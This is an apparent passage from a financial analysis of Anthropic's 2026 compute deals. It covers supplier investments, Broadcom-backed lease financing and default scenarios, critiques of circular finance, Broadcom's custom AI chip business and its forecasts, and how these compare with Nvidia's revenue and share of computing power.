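Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon had announced up to $20 billion more in investment. The S-1 describes $15 billion of this, which becomes available in $5 billion steps as the two companies reach computing capacity milestones. The other $5 billion is probably an option to invest that appears in Amazon's accounts. The $15 billion facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, or around May 2029.

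Under these conditions, Google can withhold money if Anthropic's sales fall short, which is when Anthropic would need it. Broadcom's notes have the same weakness. Amazon's money should arrive along with new machines and the bills for them. If Amazon is late, Anthropic gets neither the machines nor the money, but it also has less to pay for.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. They have not converted into shares because conversion would take Amazon's stake above its 12% limit. Google's limit is 14.99%, and either company can waive its own limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can take repayment in cash or deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

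Google and Amazon's investments would cover only a minority of Anthropic's minimum spending with each company. Google's $10 billion and the full $20 billion together equal about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google. Amazon's $25 billion in new and promised money equals 23% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon.

### Depending on rivals

Nearly all of Anthropic's largest suppliers also compete with it. Google has Gemini, Amazon and Microsoft have their own models, and SpaceXAI makes Grok. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". A supplier can see how much capacity Anthropic orders and when, which is a good clue to its plans.

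Having several suppliers limits the power any one of them has over Anthropic. If Amazon delivered late, Anthropic could give more work to Google or Microsoft. The suppliers also have a lot to lose. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 12% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $180 billion, more than Amazon's $110 billion contract. It would be odd for Amazon to damage an investment that large to help its own, less popular models.

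This argument is weaker for Google, whose Gemini is a much stronger competitor to Claude. Broadcom's chips and Anthropic's dedicated buildings make Anthropic less dependent on Google's data centres, but it still depends on Google more than its list of contracts suggests, because even the TPUs it gets through Broadcom are Google's design.

SpaceX is the least secure of the large suppliers. It competes with Anthropic and can cancel on 90 days' notice, which would leave Anthropic very little time to replace some of the capacity it uses to serve Claude. Nvidia would be a safer partner in this respect because it makes money from every AI developer, but Anthropic mostly reaches Nvidia's chips through cloud companies. The market research firm IDC (2026) saw the SpaceX deal as evidence that even a company with access to TPUs and Trainium needs Nvidia.

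AMD is attractive partly because it doesn't sell a competing model. Anthropic may also want a chip of its own. In August it hired a veteran of Google's chip work for its compute team. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) described the hire as part of a move into hardware. But the four chip families in the S-1 all come from other companies, and Anthropic would probably need a partner like Broadcom or MediaTek even for its own chip.

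## Who loses if Anthropic cannot pay

Anthropic is unlikely to miss a rent payment soon. It has close to $250 billion in cash, and its sales are still growing quickly. A missed payment is more likely later in the five-year lease, because Anthropic's bills will rise well beyond what its current revenue could cover, and many of its customers can leave at short notice.

### Revenue, cash and commitments

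Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second quarter and about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo's figures from the amended S-1. Quarterly revenue had more than doubled in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Claude compared less well with competitors' models. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

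Most of Anthropic's reported losses did not use up cash. Without the noncash donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Nearly all of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year came from notes that convert into Anthropic shares. When the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record a larger debt to the noteholders, though it paid them nothing. By Mowshowitz's count, the business generated $3.9 billion of cash in those six months, and Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The share sales in November added about $117.6 billion before fees.

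Computing costs were 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. Dina cites TechCrunch's view that the increase was more likely a blip than a lasting problem.

The TPU lease is part of that replacement. It costs $25 billion a year on average, or 37% of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year. Buildings and electricity for the chips would add roughly $9 billion. If the TPUs let Anthropic drop all its short-term capacity, which costs $20 billion a year, its computing bill would rise from $39 billion a year to about $54 billion. Revenue would have to reach $93 billion a year, 37% above the third quarter's pace, to keep computing at 58% of revenue. Anthropic's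 revenue grew by more than that in the third quarter.

This calculation leaves out the growing bills from Amazon, Google Cloud and others. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current pace. Nearly half of its roughly $900 billion of commitments falls due before the end of 2030, so the bills would average about $115 billion a year from October 2027 until then. Sean points out that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they hand over capacity, so late deliveries would postpone some of these payments.

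Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to spend. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reported. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, which would cover less than two months of its commitments for the coming year. It is now offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. A price war would hurt Anthropic as much as losing customers. At the third quarter's costs, a 42% fall in revenue would leave only enough to pay for computing.

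Customers who can leave may still stay. In April the Miami Herald reported that more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about continuing to work with it because of the federal government's actions against the company. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter.

Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year in cash on everything except computing, if the third quarter is typical. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and Anthropic paid its commitments on schedule, it would run out of money around the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half, it would run out around autumn 2029. These rough estimates assume that Anthropic signs no new contracts, cancels none and raises no more money. They suggest that a default would most likely come when the first chips were two or three years old.

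### A default in round numbers

The table uses the June financing, which had $30 billion of senior debt and $4.5 billion of junior debt, as a simple example. It assumes that all of this debt is outstanding when Anthropic stops paying, and that Broadcom arranges a sale of the racks. It leaves out interest and the costs of the sale.

| | Racks sell for $12 billion | Racks sell for $24 billion | Racks sell for $32 billion |
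|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lenders receive from the sale | $12 billion | $24 billion | $30 billion |
| Broadcom pays the senior lenders | $18 billion | $6 billion | Nothing |
| Junior lenders receive | Nothing | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Junior lenders lose | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Anthropic still owes | $22.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The senior lenders get all their money back in each case. They would lose only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion, because Broadcom's support stops at $29 billion. Each extra dollar from the sale saves Broadcom a dollar, up to a price of $30 billion. The junior lenders get money only if the racks sell for more than that.

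The last row assumes that the sale reduces Anthropic's debt and that Broadcom can reclaim what it paid, as a guarantor usually can. If the sale brings in $12 billion, Anthropic would owe $18 billion to Broadcom and $4.5 billion for the junior lenders. A company that has just defaulted is unlikely to pay all of this.

Broadcom could instead take over the lease and sublet the racks, but it would then have to pay the full rent, which also repays the junior lenders. If buyers were offering $12 billion for the racks, this would make sense only if Broadcom thought it could earn more than $16.5 billion from them, because $4.5 billion would go to the junior lenders. The advantage is that Broadcom could spread out its payments, since the rent would come to about $8 billion a year while the backstop could cost $18 billion at once.

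Broadcom could afford either. For the quarter to 3 May, Broadcom (2026) reported $10.3 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment. At that rate, it would generate the $18 billion in a little over five months.

The second financing makes the potential losses much larger, because Anthropic is the only tenant in both deals. If the second deal's racks also sold for 35% of the debt, they would bring in about $22 billion, and Broadcom would owe the senior lenders roughly another $22 billion. Broadcom would then pay about $40 billion in total, nearly a year of its free cash flow, and the junior lenders in the two deals would lose $24 billion. The actual losses should be smaller, because Anthropic will have repaid some of the first debt before the second SPV has borrowed everything.

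If Anthropic had paid part of its rent with notes, Broadcom would owe less under the backstops but would hold the notes and probably recover little on them. Google could also lose money on the buildings whose rent it supports. Anthropic's shareholders, including Google, Amazon and Broadcom, would get only what was left after all these debts were paid.

### Why the racks would probably sell for little

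Whatever stopped Anthropic from paying could also reduce the value of its chips. If businesses cut their spending on AI, or competition drove down the price of using it, other developers would need fewer chips too. Lenders call this wrong-way risk because the collateral loses value just when they need to sell it.

Selling the racks in the June deal would itself push their price down. They hold roughly a million chips, and few companies could use that many TPUs. Google might be the only serious bidder, which would put the seller in a weak position. The racks are also in buildings that Anthropic rents, so the buyer would have to take over the space or pay to move them.

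The debt falls as the chips get older. Two years into the lease, the racks would have to sell for about 55% of their original price to cover the senior debt in the June deal, or 44% in the October deal. Two-year-old racks might well sell for that much in today's shortage, but probably not in a slump with newer chips available.

Broadcom could lose little if Anthropic failed for reasons of its own, such as a serious security breach or a run of poor models. Anthropic's customers would move to Google or OpenAI, which would need more computing to serve them. Google might then pay nearly as much as the remaining debt for racks that already had power.

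Broadcom is most exposed to a slump across the whole AI industry. It would have to pay the lenders under its backstops while its other AI customers were also cutting orders, and it would still have to buy most of the $128 billion of inventory and other supplies it has promised to take. Comparing the backstops with Broadcom's present cash flow therefore understates their risk in a slump.

### Acceleration and the "commercial success" clause

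KSL reported that some defaults could make much of Anthropic's lease due at once, which lawyers call acceleration. After a year of average rent, about $100 billion of the lease would remain, so missing one quarterly payment of $6 billion could leave Anthropic owing tens of billions immediately.

Owners want this right because otherwise they would have to claim each missed payment separately while the racks lost value. Nobody would expect a company that could not pay $6 billion to pay $60 billion, but the threat of demanding it gives the owner and its lenders a strong position in negotiating lower rent or new guarantees. Anthropic's main counter-threat would be bankruptcy, in which US law would let it give up the lease and return the racks. The owner's claim for lost rent would then compete with other creditors' claims.

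A performance default is a broken promise other than a missed payment, such as failing to insure the racks. Anthropic could therefore default while it still had plenty of money, although a landlord would normally accept a quick correction. A default would also limit Anthropic's use of Broadcom's notes. Anthropic could already have lost part of Google's promised investment by then if its sales were weak.

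Under these terms, poor sales do not appear to excuse Anthropic from paying rent once it has signed a lease and received the racks. The most reassuring reading of Broadcom's April filing, that Anthropic can simply take less capacity if it does not have "continued commercial success", is therefore unlikely to be right.

The condition may still matter for capacity that Anthropic has not yet leased. The lease pays for roughly 3 gigawatts, while Broadcom's forecasts for Anthropic reach 16 gigawatts by 2028. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Broadcom could sell the unsold chips to Google or another TPU customer, and the SPVs would not borrow for racks that never arrived. The condition is a fair warning to Broadcom's shareholders about those forecasts, but it does not reduce what Broadcom owes on racks already in service.

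### The charge of circular finance

Critics of these deals say AI suppliers are paying for their own sales. Broadcom supports the debt that a special-purpose vehicle uses to buy Broadcom's chips. It has agreed to accept notes for a third of the rent, and it has bought shares in the customer. Google has invested in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for TPUs, and Google pays Broadcom to make them. Each company can report higher sales or a more valuable investment, which makes it easier to finance the next deal.

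The critics' case could hold even if everyone is honest and the demand is real. A supplier that offers easy credit will sell more chips than its customers could otherwise pay for. It records the sale when it delivers the racks, but learns only years later whether the customer can pay. If the customer fails, the supplier loses future orders, the value of its shares and whatever it has guaranteed, all at once. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and took large losses when many of those customers collapsed.

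Anthropic should be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027, according to KSL. If Anthropic cannot pay, Broadcom could therefore lose those orders as well as money on its guarantee of Anthropic. The Information's *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* called the first financing "a risky move by Broadcom".

Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, KSL reported, but warned that making several such deals in a short time adds risk. Broadcom generates about $40 billion of free cash a year, so it can manage one $29 billion promise. The October deal added a second promise, about 50% larger, less than five months later. The plan for more than 20 gigawatts would require many more such promises.

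Nvidia uses its balance sheet in a similar way, which makes Broadcom's terms look normal. But if two suppliers compete by offering credit, each has a reason to accept customers and terms it would otherwise refuse. A slump would then hurt both suppliers and the customers who rely on their credit.

### The reply and the evidence since October

Most of Anthropic's money comes from customers that are not also its suppliers, which is the best answer to the critics. Rijo reported that at the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, including about 250 that had spent more than $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Most of the telecoms companies that failed around 2000 had debts and networks long before they had enough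 paying customers, whereas Anthropic already earns more each quarter than its computing costs.

The junior lenders in June also took the risk without Broadcom's support, in exchange for 2.75 percentage points more interest than the largest supported tranche paid. If they expected to lose everything in a default, the extra interest would compensate them for about a 2.5% chance of default each year, or roughly 12% over five years. They probably thought the chance was lower, since investors usually want to do better than break even. But they would accept a higher chance if they expected to recover much of their money by selling the racks.

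The critics could accept Epoch AI's conclusion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. It means that money is available, at least when suppliers cover part of the risk. Anthropic still might not repay it, and easy credit is part of what worries the critics.

The IPO is the strongest new evidence for the defenders. Anthropic itself sold nearly 98% of the shares in the main offering, so almost all the money went to the company rather than to earlier investors (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, Oreskovic (2026) reported a price above Anthropic's range, though the $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $2 trillion that Reuters had mentioned as possible in early October. About 22% of the $117.6 billion from the two November sales came from the private sale to Broadcom, Google and five other technology companies, and it is hard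 to call the other 78% circular.

The October financing supports both sides. Tan said in Broadcom's announcement that it "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth", and the junior lenders did take on far more risk without Broadcom's support than they had in June. Yet Broadcom still had to cover 69% of the debt, the banks reportedly demanded better terms, and part of the junior debt had no committed lender. If lenders were fully confident in Anthropic, a company with its sales and cash would not need that much help.

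The third-quarter results are the critics' best new evidence, since growth slowed while Anthropic spent a larger share of its revenue on computing. One quarter with an unusual amount of short-term capacity is a weak basis for predicting a default. But it does show how quickly an operating profit can disappear when Anthropic buys computing faster than its sales grow.

On balance, the evidence since October makes a default before 2029 look unlikely, and it weakens the claim that Anthropic's demand exists only because suppliers finance it. But it does not resolve Moody's concern, because Broadcom's total exposure to one customer is larger than in June and will keep growing as the 2027 racks go into service.

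## Broadcom's custom chip business after the deals

Broadcom accepts so much exposure to Anthropic because custom AI chips have become its biggest business. AI chips and networking brought in $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, or 56% of Broadcom's revenue, and the company expects its AI revenue to double in each of the next two fiscal years. Most of that growth depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, which both need outside money to pay for their chips.

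### How Broadcom earns money on a custom chip

Broadcom's work begins with development, and customers in this industry usually pay a one-off fee towards the engineering. Broadcom does not report these fees separately, but they can only be a small part of its AI revenue, because its entire research and development budget, for software as well as chips, was $2.9 billion in the quarter.

Broadcom makes its money on custom chips by selling the finished chips. Laying out a chip costs about the same whether the customer buys ten thousand or a million, so a design that sells in large numbers is very profitable. Broadcom pays for the silicon, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and charges the customer for them plus a margin. According to StatementDog, Tan listed high-bandwidth memory in September among the supplies Broadcom had secured. His remarks suggest that the memory Broadcom does not supply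 is the ordinary kind in the servers around the chip.

Memory therefore increases Broadcom's sales without adding much profit. For example, if a TPU sells for $12,000 and earns Broadcom a gross profit of $7,200, the gross margin is 60%. If the memory then costs $2,000 more and Broadcom passes on exactly that amount, the price rises to $14,000, the gross profit stays at $7,200 and the margin falls to 51%.

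Selling finished racks has the same effect on a larger scale. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic paid about $25,000 per chip for its first racks. If $12,000 of that was the TPU and Broadcom earned 10% on the other $13,000 of trays, power supplies, cables and other parts, its gross profit per chip would be $8,500, compared with $7,200 on the TPU alone. Its revenue would more than double, but its gross margin would fall from 60% to 34%.

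Broadcom may now be selling fewer complete racks. Tan insisted in June that Broadcom sold only chips, but in September he said customers asked for computing capacity as chips "or in some cases, even in the form of racks". He put Broadcom's share of the hardware at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, while investors in the June financing paid about $34.5 billion. If both figures are right, other suppliers get $4.5 billion to $14.5 billion per gigawatt.

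Networking parts brought in the remaining 27% of AI revenue in the third quarter, or about $4.5 billion, compared with $12.2 billion for accelerators. The main product is the Tomahawk family of switch chips, which direct data between computers. Broadcom was already selling the Tomahawk 6, which handles about 100 terabits per second, and had just sent the factory the design for a version twice as fast. The Tomahawk Ultra connects chips within a rack so closely that they can work as one machine.

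Broadcom can lose an accelerator contract and still sell the customer networking chips, so its networking business depends less on winning chip designs than its accelerator business does. Charlie Kawwas said that large AI companies that do not buy Broadcom's accelerators also use its Tomahawk 6 switch chip.

### Why Tan told analysts to watch operating margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. Operating margin also subtracts the cost of research, sales and administration. Broadcom's gross margin fell from 78% to 75% in the year to August, and the company expected 73% in the next quarter. Tan responded, "Stop focusing on gross margin", according to CRN.

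He argues that Broadcom can sell far more chips without hiring many more people. Broadcom (2026) reported that revenue rose 86% over the year while operating expenses rose only 3%, to $2.1 billion. Those expenses fell from 13% of revenue to 7%, which more than offset the lower gross margin and raised operating margin from 65.5% to 67.9%.

Tan is right that a sale at a lower margin can still increase Broadcom's profit. But Broadcom had protected its operating margin by growing revenue faster than operating expenses, and it has little room left to do so. Those expenses are now 7% of revenue, so further growth can add at most seven percentage points to operating margin, even if expenses stop growing. Broadcom forecast that gross margin would fall by two points in the fourth quarter and that operating margin would fall by about the same amount, to 66%.

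These margins exclude the cost of past acquisitions and of the shares Broadcom gives its employees. Under standard accounting rules, its operating margin in the third quarter was 54%, up from 37% a year earlier. Employee shares cost $2.0 billion in the quarter, nearly as much as all the operating expenses Broadcom counts in its preferred measure.

So far, the AI chips themselves have done little to lower Broadcom's gross margin. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, put the chip division's gross margin at about 67%, correcting the 76% she had given earlier in the call. Her other figures imply that it was about the same a year earlier. The company's margin fell mainly because software, which has a gross margin of 94%, shrank from 43% of revenue to 30%. If accelerators had the 60% gross margin that Epoch AI assumes, the rest of the chip division had a margin of about 77%. Thuener expects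 the growing amount of memory in each accelerator to keep reducing the company's margin.

### AI revenue in fiscal 2026

| Quarter ended | AI revenue | Growth over a year | Share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | $8.4 billion | 106% | 43% |
| 3 May 2026 | About $10.8 billion | About 140% | 49% |
| 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion | 221% | 56% |
| 1 November 2026 (forecast) | $21.7 billion | 236% | 62% |
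| Full year (forecast) | $58 billion | 186% | 55% |

The second-quarter revenue and growth in the table are calculated from the growth rates Broadcom gave for other periods. The last two rows are forecasts because the fourth-quarter results are not due until 9 December.

Accelerator sales in the third quarter were more than 3.5 times those of a year earlier, while networking sales were a little over 2.5 times as high. Growth accelerated in the summer because Broadcom was delivering Ironwood chips in large numbers to Google and Anthropic, and had started shipping Google the 8i and OpenAI its first chip. Broadcom planned to speed up deliveries to Anthropic and begin production shipments to Meta in the fourth quarter.

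### The outlook for fiscal 2027 and 2028

Broadcom expects AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Tan said the company had secured the supplies for both years and that demand exceeded these figures. Broadcom will not update the forecast every quarter, so the figures could become outdated without a correction.

The forecast for fiscal 2027 looks cautious. From $21.7 billion in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, AI revenue would have to grow by about 12% a quarter to total $115 billion in fiscal 2027. It grew by 54% in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and Broadcom expected another 30% in the fourth. The forecast for fiscal 2028 is harder to meet, because revenue would have to grow by about 23% a quarter throughout the year, from a much higher level.

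By early May, customers had committed $164.6 billion, including software, which is less than half of the $345 billion of AI revenue in the two-year forecast. Broadcom has taken more orders since, but some of the fiscal 2028 revenue probably still depends on contracts that customers have not signed.

Tan said the forecast accounted for the land, power and buildings that customers had ready, as well as Broadcom's supplies of advanced silicon, substrates and high-bandwidth memory. He called the problem "multidimensional" because any of these could become the bottleneck at different times. Tan would raise the forecast if supplies improved, but more silicon alone would not help customers who had no place to install it.

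He also expects profit to exceed $30 per share in fiscal 2028, compared with $3.32 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. If the size of Broadcom's other businesses, its tax rate and its number of shares stay the same, earning $30 per share requires an operating margin of about 63%. Broadcom could therefore meet the target if its margin fell several points from the present level, but not if it fell much further.

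### Why $350 billion for 30 gigawatts is not a price

On the September call, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, added up the deployments Tan had described and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. He then divided Broadcom's revenue forecasts by these figures, which gave $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, far less than a competitor had suggested for its own hardware.

Dividing the $345 billion by the 30 gigawatts does not show how much Broadcom earns per gigawatt. Customers want to install 30 gigawatts if their buildings are ready. Broadcom expects to be paid the $345 billion, which Tan rounded to $350 billion, for chips and networking in two fiscal years, whether or not customers have installed them by then. Tan confused matters by treating Rasgon's low figure as proof that custom chips are cheap.

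Tan gave a more useful figure near the end of the call, when Vijay Rakesh of the bank Mizuho asked how Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would change. Tan expects it to stay in the $20 billion to $30 billion range mentioned above, because each new chip costs more but also draws more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt.

At that price, $345 billion pays for 11.5 to 17 gigawatts, or roughly half of the 30. The actual figure should be lower, because some of the revenue comes from network parts for computers that use other companies' accelerators. Tan said Broadcom estimated that "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts would go into production, which is hard to reconcile with roughly half.

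The 5 gigawatts of 8i chips planned for Anthropic in 2027 would bring Broadcom $100 billion to $150 billion, about as much as its entire AI revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 or more. Either Broadcom will deliver many of those chips after the fiscal year ends, or the forecast is far too low. The first explanation is more likely, because outsiders can identify few sites for the new TPUs.

### The customers and their chips

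Broadcom has six customers for custom accelerators. Tan said that four of them were "simply going to be huge", and he named four customers and described their plans.

| Customer | Chip | Stage in September 2026 | Deployment plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Ironwood in volume, 8i in early production, later generations in development | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | Ironwood in volume, 8i to follow | 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027, 10 GW in 2028 |
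| OpenAI | Jalapeño | First generation shipping, next one close to tape-out, third in development | 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | MTIA | Production shipments due by November | 3 GW through 2028 |
| Two others | Not named | Not given | Not given |

Google is Broadcom's longest-standing custom chip customer. It is also the safest, because it can pay for its chips itself and has a long-term agreement. Tan expects to sell it several tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year for the next several years. But he did not answer when Vivek Arya asked why Google, which says it is short of computing power, was not buying more from Broadcom. Google's use of MediaTek may be part of the reason.

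Anthropic is due to become the largest of the six customers in 2027 and remain so in 2028. It is the only one of the four named customers buying another company's design, so Broadcom can sell it chips without developing a separate one for it.

OpenAI and Broadcom announced a programme for 10 gigawatts of custom chips in October 2025. Tom's Hardware values it at $10 billion, which cannot be right for the whole programme, because Broadcom's part would be worth $200 billion to $300 billion at Tan's prices. The figure may come from a $10 billion order that Broadcom had announced a month earlier and later said was from Anthropic.

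The first chip from the programme, Jalapeño, began shipping in the quarter to August. OpenAI and Broadcom designed it around OpenAI's models, mainly for serving them, though Tan said it could run other developers' models too. Broadcom's plans for 2027 and 2028 total at least 6.3 gigawatts, which would complete most of the 10-gigawatt programme by the end of 2028. OpenAI has far less capacity running now than Anthropic, and most of the planned capacity depends on a successor to Jalapeño that had not reached tape-out in September.

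Meta uses its MTIA chips to serve AI models and choose which posts and advertisements people see. Broadcom is to deliver three generations of them by the end of 2027, which is very fast for a chip programme. Meta's 3 gigawatts are modest compared with Anthropic's plans, but Meta can pay for them from its own business.

### How Mizuho's estimates have held up

One of the estimates that Rakesh's team at Mizuho made after the March call, $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026, still looks about right. It equals the combined value of the two orders that CRN reported in December 2025. It also fits Tan's later statements, since Anthropic is deploying 1 gigawatt of Ironwood chips in 2026 and a gigawatt is worth $20 billion to $30 billion to Broadcom. If Broadcom delivered everything by the end of fiscal 2026 on 1 November, Anthropic would account for about 36% of its AI revenue that year.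 Some racks may have shipped later, because Broadcom was still speeding up deliveries in the last quarter.

Mizuho's estimate of $42 billion for 2027 is probably too low, though by less than Tan's figure of 5 gigawatts suggests. In March, Tan had forecast more than 3 gigawatts for that year. At Mizuho's 2026 price per gigawatt, $42 billion would buy only 2 gigawatts, so its analysts seem to have expected delays even then.

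Broadcom's $115 billion total for fiscal 2027 limits how much can come from Anthropic. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would account for $26 billion to $39 billion if Broadcom delivers them all in the fiscal year. That leaves $76 billion to $89 billion for Anthropic and everyone else, including Google's tens of billions, Meta's chips and networking for other companies. Anthropic's share has to be larger than Google's, so something like $40 billion to $60 billion is plausible.

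The October financing points to a similar amount. At Tan's prices, Broadcom's share of $63 billion of hardware would be about $37 billion to $55 billion. Some of that equipment will arrive after 2027, but part of the hardware in the June financing will arrive in 2027, which partly offsets the delay.

Broadcom's annual report for fiscal 2026 may help check the first estimate. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its revenue from each customer that accounts for at least 10% of the total, but not to name the customer. The figure could still be hard to interpret, because the legal buyer of some of Anthropic's racks is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV).

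### How secure the business is

Broadcom must reserve supplies years ahead, and having only six customers lets it discuss each building and power connection with them before it buys the silicon. Tan told analysts he was "so glad we have only six customers to deal with". But if Broadcom lost one, or one had a long delay, hundreds of smaller buyers could not easily make up the lost sales.

Broadcom's business will become more concentrated if its forecasts are right. If its other businesses stayed at their present size, AI would provide about 69% of revenue in fiscal 2027 and 82% in fiscal 2028. By Rasgon's count, Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 6 of the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 and 15 of the 20 planned for 2028.

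Broadcom could lose a large chip customer and remain very profitable because of its software business, but it would miss its 2028 targets. Software brought in only 30% of revenue in the third quarter but about 37% of operating profit, and software revenue grew 29% in a year.

A customer could also learn to do more of the design itself. OpenAI is on its third generation with Broadcom, and its engineers learn more about building chips with each one. Google has gone further with the TPU. Tan argues that customers will keep needing Broadcom's high-speed circuits, its experience of combining chips with memory, and its record of getting TPUs into production without having to redo the design. His argument is convincing for the next two or three years, because customers have already chosen most of the chips they will install in that time. After that, a customer could buy the difficult circuits from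 Broadcom and have the rest done more cheaply elsewhere.

Broadcom's competitors are still much smaller. MediaTek expected $2 billion from custom chips in all of 2026, about what Broadcom was earning from accelerators every two weeks by the summer. Broadcom also shipped the 8i first, even though, according to Tan, MediaTek had started on the 8t earlier. Marvell is winning networking and storage work around the TPU rather than the main processor. These companies are more likely to reduce Broadcom's prices and its share of new designs than to take its existing contracts.

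Customers' ability to pay is a more immediate weakness for Broadcom than competition. Tan said four of the six customers can pay for their own chips, and Broadcom has arranged special financing only for Anthropic and OpenAI. He compared the two to geniuses in a remote part of Mongolia who need help getting to college, and justified the help by saying each gigawatt could earn them $30 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue ran at about $68 billion a year, and it planned to have 5 gigawatts in 2026, which is roughly $14 billion per gigawatt. This comparison is a little unfair to Tan because some of the 5 gigawatts was not yet running and Anthropic uses much of its capacity for research. Even so, $30 billion looks more like what he hopes a gigawatt will earn than what it earns today.

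Broadcom's backstops on the June and October debt could together reach about $75 billion, more than the $59 billion Broadcom itself owed in August. Guarantees that large are hard to accept as "modest," Thuener's word for them, even if Broadcom never has to pay. Thuener also described such guarantees as low-risk and said the company would judge each new financing separately.

Broadcom may not have to offer Anthropic the same help for the 10 gigawatts planned for 2028. When TD Cowen analyst Joshua Buchalter asked how customers would finance that year's chips, Tan said that Anthropic's share offering would change its creditworthiness. Anthropic has since raised enough money to make that plausible. Tan said he had less clarity about OpenAI, which plans to install more than 5 gigawatts in 2028.

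## Whether the deals threaten Nvidia's dominance

Nvidia's results show little damage from custom chips so far. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, and its gross margin rose. But Broadcom's AI business is growing faster from a much smaller base, and both Anthropic and OpenAI plan to run several gigawatts of new computing on chips Nvidia does not make. How much this threatens Nvidia's dominance depends on whether dominance means receiving most of the spending on AI chips, supplying most of the computing power or being able to charge high prices.

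### Revenue

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion from AI chips and networking over almost the same period, the quarter to 1 November. Nvidia's data-centre figure also includes networking equipment.

| | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | 110% |
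| Broadcom's AI revenue | $6.5 billion | $21.7 billion (forecast) | 236% |
| Nvidia's share of the two | 89% | 83% | |

The 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates the companies gave. Nvidia's share of the combined revenue fell by about six percentage points in a year, but Nvidia added $56 billion of quarterly revenue, compared with $15 billion for Broadcom.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter, assuming it sells no data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is 12% more than in the latest quarter, but the next quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

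Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Nvidia should bring in about $342 billion in the last three quarters of fiscal 2027. Growth of 75% on those quarters alone would add $256 billion, more than four times the $57 billion that Broadcom expects to add in its fiscal 2027. Broadcom still forecasts faster percentage growth, so if both companies are right, Nvidia's share will keep slipping even as it takes most of the new revenue.

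### Computing power

Nvidia's lead is much smaller in computing power than in revenue. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares shipments from the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, and its figures appear to come from Epoch AI's database.

| Chip designer | H100-equivalents shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
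| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia shipped about three times as much computing power as Google, yet in the autumn of 2025 it earned nearly eight times as much from data centres as Broadcom did from AI. The two comparisons cover slightly different months, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Google designs the TPU itself and pays Broadcom far less than Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia for the same amount of computing power.

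These shares are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the error on most of its estimates at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's share would have been 59% if Google had shipped 1.5 times as much as estimated, and 71% if Google had shipped two-thirds as much. Epoch AI has also made large revisions to its estimates. According to its *Changelog*, a January 2026 update raised the estimated computing power of TPUs by 36%, and a March update cut the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

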